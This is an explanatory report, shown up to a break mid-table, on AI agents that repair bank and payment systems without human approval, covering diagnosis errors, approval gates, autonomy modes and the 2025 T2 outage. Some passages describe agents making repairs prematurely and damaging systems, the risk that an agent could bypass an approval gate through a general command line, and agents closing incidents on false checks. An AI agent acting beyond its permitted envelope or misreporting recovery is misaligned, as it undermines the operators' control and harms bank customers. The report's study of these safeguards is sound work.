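# AI agents that repair bank and payment systems without human approval: how they work, what can go wrong, and who must report and answer for it

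## How banks handle IT failures, and what "no-touch" response means

In no-touch incident response, software detects a fault in a computer system and repairs it without waiting for a person to approve the repair. Simple forms are old, such as a program that restarts another program after it crashes. More recently, cloud providers have begun selling AI agents that do this work. An AI agent is software built on a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing what to inspect or do next. It can look for the cause of an unfamiliar fault and change the running system to fix it. Banks have started to use these products, so far mostly to investigate faults while engineers decide on the repair. Whether a bank should also let the agent make repairs without approval depends on how often the agent is right and what happens to people's money when it is wrong.

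### The systems behind a payment

A payment that takes a second at the till passes through systems that belong to several companies. In the Bank of England's *How do card payments work?*, a customer taps a card to buy a cup of coffee, and the company that supplies the card reader tells Visa about the purchase. Visa works with that company and the customer's bank to move the money towards the café's account. Once a day, Visa works out what the banks owe overall, and the Bank of England moves those sums between the accounts that banks hold with it, a step central bankers call settlement. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand splits an electronic payment into five steps, and the payer's bank must confirm, well before settlement, that funds are available.

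A bank transfer starts in the bank's app. The app sends the instruction to a payment service, the bank's own software for checking and sending payments, and the bank records the debit in its core ledger, the master record of who holds how much. The instruction then leaves the bank over a payment network, which for transfers between people in Britain is often Faster Payments, run by the company Pay.UK, according to the Bank of England's *What are payments and how might they change?*. The Bank of England settles these transfers through its real-time gross settlement system. Seven retail payment systems settle there, including Visa Europe and Mastercard Europe, according to the Bank's *A brief introduction to the Real Time Gross Settlement system and CHAPS*.

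Many of these layers run on computers and databases rented from a cloud provider. So many British financial firms depend on the same few providers that the Treasury has designated four of them (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle) as "critical third parties", which regulators began to oversee on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

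A bank's engineers cannot repair a defect in a cloud provider's systems, as an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, showed in October 2025. According to AWS, a hidden defect in an automated system for managing internet addresses cut off access to one of its databases in Virginia for almost three hours, and customers could not reliably start new servers there until well into the next day. Retail Banker International's *AWS outage industry reaction* reported that the outage affected the apps of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland in Britain, and that ANZ customers in Australia had intermittent problems for much of the day. The most that a bank, or any agent it uses, can do in such a case is a failover, which means switching the bank's own service to a standby system elsewhere.

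### An incident from alarm to review

Engineers call such a period an incident, meaning that a service fails to do what its users rely on it to do, or is at credible risk of failing. Regulators have their own definitions, which determine what a bank must report. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on automated operations, gives an example that shows the stages. A new release of a payment service keeps data in memory and never clears it. The memory fills, the program stalls while it tries to free some, and payments slow down. The checkout page then retries the slow payments, which adds traffic and slows everything further.

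Detection happens when monitoring software registers that payments are taking longer than the agreed limit and raises an alarm. One fault can set off several alarms, so during triage someone groups the related ones, judges how serious the incident is and passes it to the team responsible for the failing part. Diagnosis is the search for the cause, which here is the new release. Repair, or remediation, is the change to the running system that ends the incident. Verification is the check that the change worked. In a later review, the team asks how the release got through and corrects its tests, alarms or procedures.

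In this example, a careless engineer would go wrong at the verification step. Restarting the payment service empties the memory, so payments speed up and a quick check shows a healthy system. But the faulty release is still running, and the memory has begun to fill again. A rollback to the earlier version of the software removes the cause. Even then, Zhao and colleagues count the service as recovered only when response times and the queues of work waiting further down the line have both returned to an acceptable state.

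### Who does this work today

At night and at weekends, an on-call engineer handles failures, and may specialise in a different system from the one that failed. At an AWS conference in Sydney, Jason Sandery, head of cloud services at Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), described a typical call, as reported in iTnews' *CBA's DevOps agent is helping on-call engineers on 2am wake-up duty*. The engineer has to get out of bed, find a laptop and a quiet spot, and log in through several layers of security. This takes 20 to 30 minutes on a good day, before any investigation starts. If the problem is too hard for the first engineer, a second has to wake up and log in too. The serious investigation then takes one to three hours, or more. On Sandery's figures, a hard fault at night can take four hours to diagnose.

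Engineers keep runbooks for known types of fault. These are written repair procedures that set out what to check, which command to run, how to tell whether it worked and whom to call if it did not. Runbooks go out of date. Zhao and colleagues point out that a procedure which ended last year's incident can be unsafe after a redesign of the underlying storage.

Banks also restrict who may change a production system, meaning a live one that customers use. Ordinarily an engineer files a request that states what will change, what could go wrong and how to reverse the change, and someone else approves it. This review is useful because operators' own actions have long been a prominent source of outages. Because it is slow, ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, provides two alternatives to the full procedure. Emergency changes get a faster approval. Standard changes are low-risk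 and routine, so managers authorise the whole type once, in advance. Authorising standard changes this way is the closest ordinary practice to giving an agent a list of permitted repairs, as a bank might do.

Regulation partly determines how long a repair may take. UK rules on operational resilience require a bank to identify its important business services, such as making payments, and to set an impact tolerance for each, which is the longest disruption it considers tolerable given the harm to customers and the financial system. The bank must be able to stay within that limit even in a severe disruption. If a bank set its tolerance for payments at four hours, a night like the one Sandery described could use up all four before anyone entered a fix.

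### Three things sold as "self-healing"

The promise to shorten such nights often goes by the name of "self-healing", and the name covers three quite different technologies.

One is the fixed script or rule. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers, has "self-healing" features that work this way. When a container (a packaged program) fails, Kubernetes restarts it according to a policy that people have set, and when a copy of a program disappears, Kubernetes creates another to maintain the number people specified. It does this without diagnosing why the program failed. If the faulty payment release ran out of memory and crashed, Kubernetes could keep restarting it after each crash for as long as the release stayed in place.

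AIOps, short for artificial intelligence for IT operations, is the use of machine learning on the data that systems produce about themselves. The research firm Gartner introduced the term in 2016. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 183 papers on the use of language models in the field, describe the data as metrics (measurements such as memory use), logs (records of events) and traces (the path of a single request through many services). AIOps models detect unusual patterns in this data, group related alerts and rank the likely causes, but they seldom repair anything. Zhang and colleagues found that before language models arrived, work on automatic repair mostly stopped at sorting incidents or recommending a solution.

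Unlike a script, an agent built on a language model chooses its next step based on what it has just found. It might detect slow payments, query the traces, notice a recent release and then inspect that release. Zhao and colleagues count a system as an agent if it has at least two of four properties: an explicit goal, a running record of the investigation and its hypotheses, repeated selection of what to look at next, and a decision to stop, escalate or act based on new evidence. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, part of the documentation for its Azure SRE Agent, explains that a script runs the same action every time, while the agent might respond to the same symptom by restarting a service in one case and adding capacity in another. Customers are paying for that flexibility, but it also means that nobody can tell in advance exactly what the agent will do, as they could by reading a script.

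### Where the person stands

"No-touch" and "zero-touch" are industry terms with no legal definition. Claims of AI adoption have a similar problem, and *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advised readers to treat them sceptically, partly because they lack a clear definition. This report calls incident response no-touch when no person has to act between the detection of a fault and the action taken on it, so the repair would go ahead even if no engineer responded to the alarm.

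The test depends on the person's role at the moment of repair, and the software's permissions limit what that role can be. Software that only gives advice, or that can only read data to investigate, cannot carry out a no-touch repair because a person has to make the change. No-touch response requires write authority, which is permission to change a production system. Write authority alone is not enough, because a bank can grant it and still require a person to approve each action. The table lists these roles alongside the authority levels, L0 to L4, that Zhao and colleagues use.

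| Where the person stands | What the software may do | Level | No-touch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the repair | Analyse data (L0), advise (L1) or investigate with read-only access (L2) | L0–L2 | No |
| Approves each action | Prepare a repair, then wait for a yes | L3 | No |
| Watches, with power to stop it | Repair unless someone intervenes | L4 | Yes |
| Reviews afterwards | Repair, then report | L4 | Yes |
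| Absent | Repair, with nobody assigned to look | None | Yes |

The last row has no level because L4 still assumes that people set the policy and review exceptions. The row for watching is placed where it is, even though a person is present, because the repair does not depend on that person, and a restart can finish before anyone has read the alert.

CBA's arrangement belongs in the top row. When an alarm goes off, the bank sends it to the engineer's phone and to an AWS agent at the same time, so the engineer logs in to find a likely cause and some suggested repairs. The agent investigates on its own, but a person is still needed for the repair. AWS has since renamed the product Ops Agent and describes it as able to act on a customer's systems, which puts it in the second row. It proposes the exact operation, the target and the steps for undoing it, and AWS promises that "nothing runs until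 you approve".

Of the 22 research systems based on language models that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 gave advice, six investigated with read-only access, and two made repairs on their own within set limits. None worked under step-by-step approval. Commercial products have gone further. Azure SRE Agent has a Review mode, in which an administrator approves or denies each infrastructure change, and an Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts immediately and reports what it did. Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends Review for production incidents, but new incident response plans default to Autonomous. A new agent starts with read-only access, so it can't make changes until the customer grants write permission. A bank that grants this permission and overlooks the default mode has no-touch response, perhaps unintentionally.

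### Three test cases

An automatic restart under a rule that people wrote is no-touch by the definition, and banks have used such restarts for years. Simon Davies, CBA's head of core banking technology, said that for a class of known issues the bank "could already take action without any human intervention", iTnews reported. People choose the condition and the response beforehand, and the machine determines only whether the condition holds. Because anyone can read the rule, the behaviour is predictable, but that doesn't make it safe. The AWS outage of October 2025 also began in conventional automation.

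A response is still no-touch when an agent chooses from ten pre-approved actions, because people approved the types of action but nobody approved the specific action on this system for this fault. If the agent can apply those ten actions to any of 200 services, it has 2,000 possible first moves, and no committee has considered each one. Engineers call the limited set of actions, targets and rates within which the agent can act without further approval an action envelope. Marketing tends to blur the difference between approving each response and approving a list. Kasisto (2025), which sells AI to banks, announced a product that "executes approved responses". This could mean that a person approves each response at the time or that a person approved a list months earlier, and a bank needs to know which it is buying.

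The hardest case is an agent that writes its own repair command. Azure SRE Agent can compose almost any command that Azure's command-line tool accepts, including commands that restart an application, resize a server or grant someone access rights. Microsoft blocks deletions and all commands to the store that holds passwords and keys, and the agent cannot modify anything under a read-only lock. Otherwise, the agent is limited only by the permissions the customer has granted. In Review mode, a person sees the command before it runs, so the response is not no-touch, even though the machine has the most freedom here. An automatic restart is no-touch because nobody approves it. A bank therefore has to decide separately how much the machine may choose and whether a person must approve the choice.

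Even in Autonomous mode, an agent may need a person's help. If it lacks permission to change a particular resource, it asks a user for temporary access, according to Microsoft. The agent can therefore repair one server without human involvement, then stop at the next until someone responds.

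## How an agent detects, diagnoses and repairs a fault

During an incident, an agent repeatedly gathers evidence about the system and uses it to narrow down what might be wrong, until it either changes the system or hands over to a person. After a change, it reads the evidence again to see whether service has recovered. Zhao and colleagues define an agent by its ability to go back for more evidence when it does not have enough to decide.

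They write a single turn of the loop roughly as follows:

d ~ π(B, O, G, K, T, P)

Here d is the agent's decision, which can be a query, a test, a repair, an escalation or a decision to stop. The agent bases it on its current view of the possible causes (B), its observations so far (O), a map of which services depend on which (G), operational knowledge such as runbooks (K), the available tools (T), and the bank's policies and permissions (P). π is the agent's way of choosing. The wavy line means that the choice is partly random, so the same evidence can lead to different decisions on different runs. If d is a repair, it must belong to the set of actions that the agent may take without a new human decision. Stronger evidence for a cause does not enlarge that set.

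The faulty payment release described earlier can illustrate the loop. Suppose a bank puts it live at 14:00. By 15:10 it has almost filled the memory, payments that took a fifth of a second take several seconds, and checkout pages are resending them. Retries multiply when several layers of software each resend requests. In an example from *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026), one service calls a second, which calls a third, and each caller retries up to three times. The third service can then receive about nine times its normal traffic while it is already failing. At the bank, the delay spreads to everything that waits for a payment, and the first alarm comes from the checkout page.

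### Reading the evidence

The agent learns from the alarm only that checkouts are slow, so it reads several kinds of record. Metrics show that memory use on the payment servers has climbed since 14:00. Logs contain thousands of timeouts and some long pauses. Traces show that a slow checkout spends nearly all its time waiting for the payment service. The change record lists a release at 14:00. The dependency map shows that the checkout page calls the payment service, which calls the ledger. A delay in the payment service would therefore slow the checkout page, but slowness in the checkout page itself would not explain full memory on the payment servers.

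Zhao and colleagues recommend converting these records into facts in a fixed format before the agent reasons about them. Each fact should include the component, the measurement, the period, the normal level and the query that produced it, with a link to the original record. One such fact might be that memory use on the payment servers reached 92% between 14:00 and 15:10, against a usual 55%. Each fact should also include the software version, because log formats change between releases and an agent could mistake a new format for new behaviour.

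Gaps in the records cause much of the trouble at this step. Systems often keep traces for only a sample of requests, clocks on different machines disagree, and some data arrives too late for the agent's decision. Logs can also contain text written by people outside the bank, so not all of the agent's evidence is trustworthy.

Agents can also misread missing data or fail to compare an incident with normal operation. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 diagnostic runs by nine agent designs on a test system in which researchers had deliberately broken services. Two members of the team reviewed all 154 runs in which one of the better designs had blamed the wrong service, 50 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 104 with Qwen 3.5 Plus. In 30% of the Sonnet failures and 44% of the Qwen failures, the agent had taken silence or missing data as a sign of health. This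 is a serious mistake in the payment case, since a stalled server may stop writing logs. In 26% of the Sonnet failures and 52% of the Qwen failures, the agent never compared the incident with a healthy period. Without that comparison, an agent may blame a service for 300 warnings that it produces every day.

An agent can also make the opposite error, because a well-monitored component produces more records, and so more signs of trouble, than a poorly monitored one. Zhao and colleagues therefore want missing observations explicitly recorded as missing.

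### Rival explanations and the next probe

The agent now has to work out the cause from the facts it has collected. Slow payments and heavy traffic fit at least three explanations, so the agent looks for an observation that would help tell them apart. Measuring the checkout page's response time again would be useless, because the page would be slow under all three.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | What the agent finds |
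|---|---|---|
| A surge of customers | First attempts at payment rise before the slowdown | First attempts are level, and only repeats have risen |
| A slow ledger | The payment service spends its time waiting for the ledger | The ledger answers at its usual speed |
| The 14:00 release | Memory climbs only on servers with the new version | Two servers still on the old version are steady |

The last probe is the most useful of the three because the two old servers handle the same kind of payment at the same time of day as the rest, so the version is the most obvious difference. At this step, Zhao and colleagues want the agent to record the evidence for and against each hypothesis, the symptoms it leaves unexplained, and the observation that would best distinguish it from the others.

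They define a root cause as the earliest condition in the chain under investigation on which an operator could have acted. In the payment case, this is the release. The checkout page may have far more errors, but the release caused them. Agents often confuse the root cause with its effects. In 42% of the Sonnet failures and 33% of the Qwen failures that Lu and colleagues examined, the agent had relied too heavily on the most prominent signal.

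Stopping too early is at least as common. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) analyses 100 failed diagnoses by a simple agent. In 57, the agent stopped before it reached the true cause. In 35, it listed the true cause but ranked another above it, and in the remaining eight it found clear evidence of the true cause but left it out of the answer. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes agents that settled on a plausible explanation after inspecting a single abnormal service. Others confirmed that the connection between services was normal but did not check the next place, such as the routing rules. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, a 2026 evaluation of how language models reason about cloud faults, found that fixating on an early idea, picking evidence arbitrarily and getting stuck all strongly predicted a wrong answer.

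The evidence that agents should search for longer is mixed. In most of the designs for which Lu and colleagues counted steps, failed runs took more steps than successful ones. Successful runs used the result of one query to choose the next, while failed runs queried unrelated services or repeated shallow queries. A longer search also turns up more things that look wrong. In *AOI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a way that made it search more deeply, then gave it a fault in the advertising service of a test shop. The untrained version looked at two things and correctly blamed the advertising service. The trained version found the same errors, kept searching, saw that the product catalogue was also affected, and wrongly blamed the catalogue.

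Some of these habits can be corrected. Lu and colleagues built an add-on that gives the agent an overview of the available data before its first query, then makes it check for evidence that agents commonly skip and reconcile its answer with what it has found. Accuracy rose in all fourteen setups they tried. Agents with the add-on were less likely to skip evidence, but about as likely as before to confuse the calling service with the one it called.

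An agent can also name the right service without understanding what happened. Lu and colleagues compared the agents' accounts of how a fault had spread with the route it actually took, and found the accounts incomplete even in runs with the right answer. This may not matter to a bank that only wants to know which team to call, but it matters a lot if the agent is going to make the repair, because knowing which service is at fault isn't enough to choose a repair.

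### Choosing the repair

A repair consists of an operation, a target and any settings the operation needs, such as "return the payment service to version 41". In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested the choice of repair separately from diagnosis, using 302 incidents in a demonstration web shop. For each incident, they listed the valid combinations of operation and target. Even the best language-model system chose an invalid repair in about four of every ten incidents it had diagnosed correctly. For example, when there is a fault in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, a program might correctly identify the affected service and then propose restarting it, which does not fix the address lookup. A restart also does not fix a faulty traffic rule, which requires restoring the old rule.

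In the payment case, "the payment service is short of memory" is a true diagnosis, but the agent could respond to it by restarting the servers, giving them more memory or rolling back the release, and only the rollback would remove the cause. Raising the memory limit is the standard response to memory pressure in the fixed rules that Qi and colleagues used for comparison, but here it would only give the faulty release more memory to fill. A restart would delay the failure by about 70 minutes, the time the release first took to fill the memory, or less if traffic is heavier.

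A restart also hides the problem, because it wipes the server's memory, which an engineer could have examined to see what was piling up. Once the alarm clears, an agent that stores past incidents may record the restart as a cure for slow payments. Zhao and colleagues warn that one wrong diagnosis can become evidence for the next, and recommend that agents store verified outcomes and give stored knowledge an expiry date. It may still make sense to restart a few servers so that customers can pay during the rollback, as long as the agent does not record the incident as over.

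### A single gate for every change

Up to this point the agent has only read data and made plans. Zhao and colleagues propose an architecture that physically separates this work from the power to change anything. The design is a blueprint based on published systems, with four layers, which they call planes.

- The evidence plane collects metrics, logs, traces, change records and the dependency map, and turns them into dated facts.
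- The cognitive plane holds the agent's picture of the system and its competing hypotheses, and chooses the next step.
- The tool plane carries out the agent's requests through a broker, a program that checks each request against a defined format, a budget and the agent's permissions. It sorts tools into those that read, those that test and those that write, meaning that they change the system.
- The assurance plane looks for contradictions in the diagnosis, checks the conditions for an action before and after it, and brings in a person where the policy requires one.

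While it is only reading, the agent can cycle through the first three planes as often as its budget allows. It must request every change to the running system through a gate in the assurance plane, and the result of the change comes back as new evidence. The single gate gives the bank one place to enforce its rules and one complete record of what the agent did. A general command line would defeat this purpose because the agent could use it to bypass the gate.

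The gate receives a proposed action and allows it, refuses it or passes it to a person. For the payment rollback, the gate would have to check that version 41 is still available and can read the data version 42 wrote, and that the agent has permission to change the payment service. It would also have to establish how many servers the agent may change at once. It should have a written test for success before the agent changes anything. If the platform allows a dry run, the agent can preview the change first.

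Two designs use such a gate. In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), the agent can act only by filling in a form with one of seven permitted actions, such as restarting a named service after giving it a set time to finish its current work. The agent cannot write commands itself. A separate program checks the form and carries out the action if the form is valid. Otherwise, the program returns the reason, and the agent may try again up to three times. The design's safety comes from the short list of actions and the checking program, so it does not depend on trusting the agent.

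*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai and Yu, 2026) presents GuardedAct, a system that tests repairs before making them. A language model produces a ranked list of repairs, and GuardedAct tries each one on a simulated copy of the system to estimate its blast radius, which is how much damage it could do to other services. GuardedAct then carries out low-risk repairs automatically and sends high-risk ones to a person. The simulation adds about eight seconds to the recovery time, whereas an engineer may need 20 to 30 minutes just to log in.

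Neither design guarantees the right repair. The first system would accept a restart of the payment service as a valid form. The second might class restarting one server at a time as low-risk, but the faulty release would still be running afterwards. A gate that checks whether an action is permitted and how much harm it could do will tend to favour mild repairs, including ones that do not work.

### Looking and changing as separate jobs

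AOI (Autonomous Operations Intelligence) applies the same separation inside the agent. Yang and colleagues divide the work among four components that each use a language model and have different permissions.

The Observer keeps track of the hypotheses and decides what to do next, but it cannot run commands. To get information, it sends an instruction to the Probe, which can run only commands that read data. To make a repair, it sends an instruction to the Executor, the only component that can change the system. Every command the Executor issues must match one of 47 patterns on an approved list. The Executor can use the Probe for one last check before it acts, and it logs everything it does. The Compressor removes repeated lines from what these components send to the Observer and summarises the rest, because language models tend to overlook details in the middle of very long texts.

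In the payment incident, the Observer might request memory use by software version. The Probe runs the query, the Compressor reduces the output to a few lines, and the Observer reads those lines together with its summaries of earlier turns. It then requests another probe, orders a repair or submits its answer. This cycle can run at most 15 times.

The roles are split because a mistaken write can do much more harm than a mistaken read. A pointless restart interrupts payments, but a pointless query only wastes a few seconds, so the Probe can explore freely. Yang and colleagues credit the split for much of AOI's advantage in tests over STRATUS, an earlier repair system. They had seen STRATUS damage the system it was investigating by making repairs too early.

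The protection has limits. Yang and colleagues write that the Executor acts only after the system has gathered and verified enough evidence, but in their published algorithm the Observer decides when the evidence is sufficient. If it accepts a wrong diagnosis, the only remaining barrier is the approved list of command patterns, which cannot show whether the diagnosis is right. The Compressor can also introduce errors, because the Observer sees only its summary and never the raw output. If the summary leaves out the one line that mentions the 14:00 release, the Observer cannot detect the omission. It can send the Probe to look again, but it needs a reason to do so.

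### Checking that service has recovered

If the gate approves the rollback, a careful agent starts with one server, compares it with the others for a few minutes and then continues with the rest. The command can still stop halfway, leaving some servers on the old version and others on the new one. When the rollback finishes, the platform reports success, but this is not evidence that customers can pay. As Zhao and colleagues point out, such a report only means that the platform accepted the command.

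Yang and colleagues describe a repair that required more than fixing the cause. On a test system for hotel bookings, they deleted a setting that the databases needed to obtain disk space. AOI found databases that could not start and other services crashing because of them, traced both problems to the missing setting, and recreated it. The Observer predicted that this would not be enough because the old requests for disk space were stuck, so the Executor deleted those requests and restarted the services. The Probe then confirmed that all 12 programs were running, and the test system separately checked that the services responded. The incident took 13 turns and 19 minutes.

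"All programs running" was a reasonable test there, because the programs had been crashing. It would be worthless in the payment case, because the faulty release runs well for the first hour after a restart. The agent has to understand the fault to choose a check that fits it. Laboratory tests avoid this difficulty because the fault is known in advance. *MicroRemed* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), a set of repair tests for language models, introduces each fault itself, so if it overloads the processor of one service, it checks that processor after the repair. A bank isn't told the fault in advance. An agent that believes the problem was full memory will check the memory after a restart, find it nearly empty and close the incident.

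The agent has to watch memory use for a while after a repair to tell whether the fault is fixed. Memory use climbs again at the old rate after a restart but stays level after a rollback. Ten minutes of data would probably be enough to see the difference, but a check 30 seconds after the repair would miss it.

Even then the incident is not over. Suppose the payment service now answers customers promptly, but 60,000 payments from the past hour are still waiting to be entered in the ledger. New payments arrive at 100 a second and the ledger can process 120, so the queue shrinks by 20 a second and takes 50 minutes to clear. Until then, response times look normal but thousands of customers have out-of-date balances. Zhao and colleagues therefore count downstream queues as part of recovery.

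The queue might also not shrink at all. If the payment service resends entries that have waited too long, and this raises the total to 130 a second, the queue grows by ten a second even though the faulty release is gone. Engineers call this a metastable failure, in which the effects of a temporary fault persist after the fault has ended. In the standard case that *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) examines, the queues stay full and the server does almost no useful work long after the trigger has disappeared. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) explains that the server cannot catch up because repeats crowd out original requests. The server spends effort answering repeats of requests it has already served, so its useful capacity falls as its load rises.

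The usual remedy is to turn some traffic away until the queue has cleared. In the example in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, making each client wait longer before retrying after each failed attempt worked better and removed the failure entirely. Either remedy is another change to a live system, so the agent has to put it through the gate too, with a diagnosis that now concerns the retries instead of the release.

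### When the repair does not work

If the checks fail, the agent should first undo its repair. Engineers call this a rollback, the same term they use for reversing the bank's release. For example, if raising the memory limit brought no lasting improvement, the agent should restore the old limit so that its next attempt starts from a known state. Some repairs cannot be reversed, and for those the gate is the last chance to prevent harm.

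The agent can then try something else. *MicroRemed* also presents a repair system, ThinkRemed, that works this way. One component writes a repair script, a second runs it and a third checks the result. After a failure, the first component receives the outcome, can request more information from the running system and writes a new script, up to a maximum number of attempts. The limit keeps the repair from taking too long and the record of earlier attempts from growing too large for the language model to process. The limit also helps because every attempt alters the evidence. After three restarts, the steady climb in memory use that pointed to the release has become a series of short climbs and sudden drops, which makes it much harder to see when the trouble began.

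An agent should call a person when it runs out of attempts, when the gate blocks its repair, or when the evidence cannot distinguish between the remaining explanations. Nissist, one of the two systems in Zhao and colleagues' audit that made repairs on their own, carries out the actions that its tools support and leaves the rest to the on-call engineer. An agent that has settled on the wrong cause is harder to guard against, because it does not recognise that it needs help. Many tests make this problem worse by assuming that the true cause is always on a list of known candidates. Zhao and colleagues argue that tests should instead count a well-judged escalation as correct.

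The engineer who takes over from the agent needs a record of its hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, every action it took and the effect, and what it could not observe. Without that record, an engineer called after three automatic restarts could be worse off than one called at the first alarm, because the restarts have wiped the memory that would have shown what went wrong.

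## The argument for repairing without waiting for approval

An agent that has settled on a repair can make it at once, or wait until an engineer approves it. The case for making it at once has four premises:

1. Outages of payment services do serious harm.
2. The harm grows with every minute of the outage.
3. Waiting for people takes up much of the recovery time.
4. Agents choose repairs well enough.

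Even if these premises hold for only some kinds of fault, the agent should repair those faults without waiting for approval, and people should check the repairs afterwards. The fourth premise is vague, though, because how reliable an agent has to be depends on how much harm a delay or a wrong repair would do.

### What an outage costs

In 2025 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee asked nine banks and building societies how often IT failures had stopped customers from using their services, and for how long. They reported at least 803 hours of outages between January 2023 and February 2025, according to the BBC's *Banks to pay customers millions after month's worth of IT outages*. Financial Institutions News' *Bank IT outages of over 800 hours in 2 years* (2025) counts at least 158 incidents, which makes the average about five hours. The total is roughly three and a half hours per institution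 per month.

These figures are rough. BCS, the professional body for IT in Britain, went through the banks' letters and counted 132 incidents that affected customers (*Top 9 Banks Letter Responses*, 2025). The totals also leave out two failures that fell on payday for many people, one at Barclays and one at Lloyds. In the Barclays failure, 56% of online payments failed, and the bank expected to pay between £5 million and £7.5 million in compensation.

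Most incidents are much milder. Financial firms in the EU must report "major" IT incidents to their regulators, and the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counted 3,383 of them in a year. About 32% affected no transactions, and another 26% affected fewer than 1,000. Only 30 incidents, or about 1%, affected more than a million. Half of the reports put the cost at nothing or under €1,000. The cost figures are unreliable, because the field was blank in 15% of reports and the authorities suspect that some firms didn't count staff time. The figures also cover only the firms' own costs, so harm to customers, such as being unable to pay the rent, is included only if the firm owed compensation.

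So the first premise is true of a small share of incidents, and those cause most of the damage. The European Supervisory Authorities suggest that fast detection and repair may explain why so many of the others did little harm. If so, the low figures support acting quickly, but nobody has compared these incidents with similar ones that took longer to repair.

### The T2 failure of 27 February 2025

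One of the most serious incidents of that year hit T2, the system in which the European Central Bank (ECB) and the euro area's national central banks settle large payments between banks. T2 handled about €1.9 trillion on an average day in 2025. A related system, T2S, settles trades in securities such as bonds. T2S slowed and then stopped from 08:07 on 27 February, and T2 did the same from 10:15, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *SRB consults on operational guidance on resolvability testing for banks* (2025).

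The ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* explains that part of the storage system had failed at the same moment as the mechanism that should have taken over from it, which the vendor had never seen before. The central banks' crisis managers instead suspected an error in the database that T2 and T2S shared, according to the Reuters reconstruction *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (TimesLIVE, 2025). Switching to the standby site would have copied such an error across, so they delayed the switch while staff searched the transactions for it. At 11:30 they opened an emergency channel, in which banks had to enter each payment by hand, and a few dozen payments went through.

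The ECB found the broken hardware in the afternoon. Staff started the failover shortly before 16:00 and finished at 17:15, and settlement resumed at 18:00. T2S had been down for about ten hours and T2 for about eight. (The ECB's annual report reverses these durations, but the start times fit the order in *Market consultation on the effectiveness of cut-off delays* by the ECB's Debeaumont (2026).) Nearly eight of the ten hours that T2S was down passed before anyone began the repair.

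More than 15,000 people in Greece, mostly elderly and poor, got their welfare payments late, and many people in Austria got their salaries and pensions late. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, reported an "important increase" in failed securities trades, including trades in currencies that T2S does not handle.

The ECB's post-mortem led to 20 actions on technical monitoring, business continuity, decision-making and communication, most of which were complete by the end of 2025. In its annual report, the ECB says the failover was late because it ran precautionary checks after wrongly suspecting the database. The day after the outage, it said it would look for ways to find the root cause sooner, according to Business Day's *ECB's multi-trillion payments breakdown raises concerns in Europe* (2025). An independent review of five major incidents in 2020 had already found weaknesses in failover testing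 and crisis communication, according to the ECB.

The right repair was available all day, but people spent most of the day deciding not to use it. The crisis managers were waiting for a correct diagnosis, which faster approval would not have given them. An agent that had started the failover at 08:30 would have saved hours, but it would have been right by luck unless it had first ruled out a database error. If there had been one, the failover could have corrupted the standby site. An agent that read the same evidence might well have blamed the database too, so the incident is not a clear case for no-touch repair.

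### Whether every minute counts

Much of the harm from the T2 outage came from payments missing a deadline. Some cleared too late for banks in Greece and Austria to process them in time for Friday, so people did not receive money they were due that morning. Reuters reported that the outage could have affected millions if it had lasted into Friday, which was the end of the month and payday for many public-sector workers.

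The ECB later asked banks how late they could keep their own systems open after such an outage. Of the 107 that answered, ten could not go past the normal 18:00 close without significant effort, ten had no limit, and more than half could stay open until at least 22:00, according to Debeaumont. Ten more minutes of outage at 11:00 would have done these banks very little harm, but the same extension just before a bank's own limit could have delayed its customers' money by a day.

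The second premise is therefore strictly false for this kind of payment, because the harm comes in jumps as deadlines are missed. It is closer to true on average, since a bank does not know in advance when a fault will strike. Suppose a deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in a four-hour window. Ten extra minutes of outage then have a 1 in 24 chance of running past it, and twenty minutes have twice that chance, so the expected harm rises steadily with the length of the outage.

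The premise is easier to support for card payments and ordinary transfers, because new customers are trying to pay every minute. Backlogs also prolong the disruption. The ledger in the earlier example has little spare capacity, so it would need five minutes to catch up on each minute in which it processed nothing.

### How much of the recovery is waiting

The third premise is the hardest to check because the following studies divide incidents into stages without a separate one for approval. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) divides incidents at Microsoft into detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) uses the same four stages, and *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) uses a similar set with a review at the end. If an engineer finds the cause in 20 minutes and then waits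 another 20 for a manager's permission, the wait is counted as mitigation time.

Published times often lack units as well. Company policy kept Chen and colleagues from publishing the real numbers, so they report that incidents in generative AI services took an average of 1.12 "time units" to mitigate, against 0.65 for other services. *Diviner* (2026), which analyses several thousand incidents in systems that rank and recommend content, gives each time only as a multiple of the median.

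These studies show that approval is one delay among many, and removing it would not shorten the others. Chen and colleagues found that people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, and that many then went to the wrong team first. *Diviner* found that median mitigation times differed more than tenfold between causes. Engineers could end some incidents by reverting a change or moving traffic elsewhere, but others required them to repair data and check the results across several services. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) names gaps in what engineers know about past incidents as a leading cause of delay.

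The ECB's systems offer a few real timings.

| Incident | Before the repair began | Repair and restart |
|---|---|---|
| T2S, 27 February 2025: storage hardware | Almost 8 hours | About 2 hours |
| T2, 24 November 2025: faulty software update | About 4 hours | 45 minutes |
| T2, 5 May 2025: mainframe hardware | Under 2 hours for both together | |
| TIPS, six minor incidents in 2025 | 16 seconds to 3 minutes for both together | |

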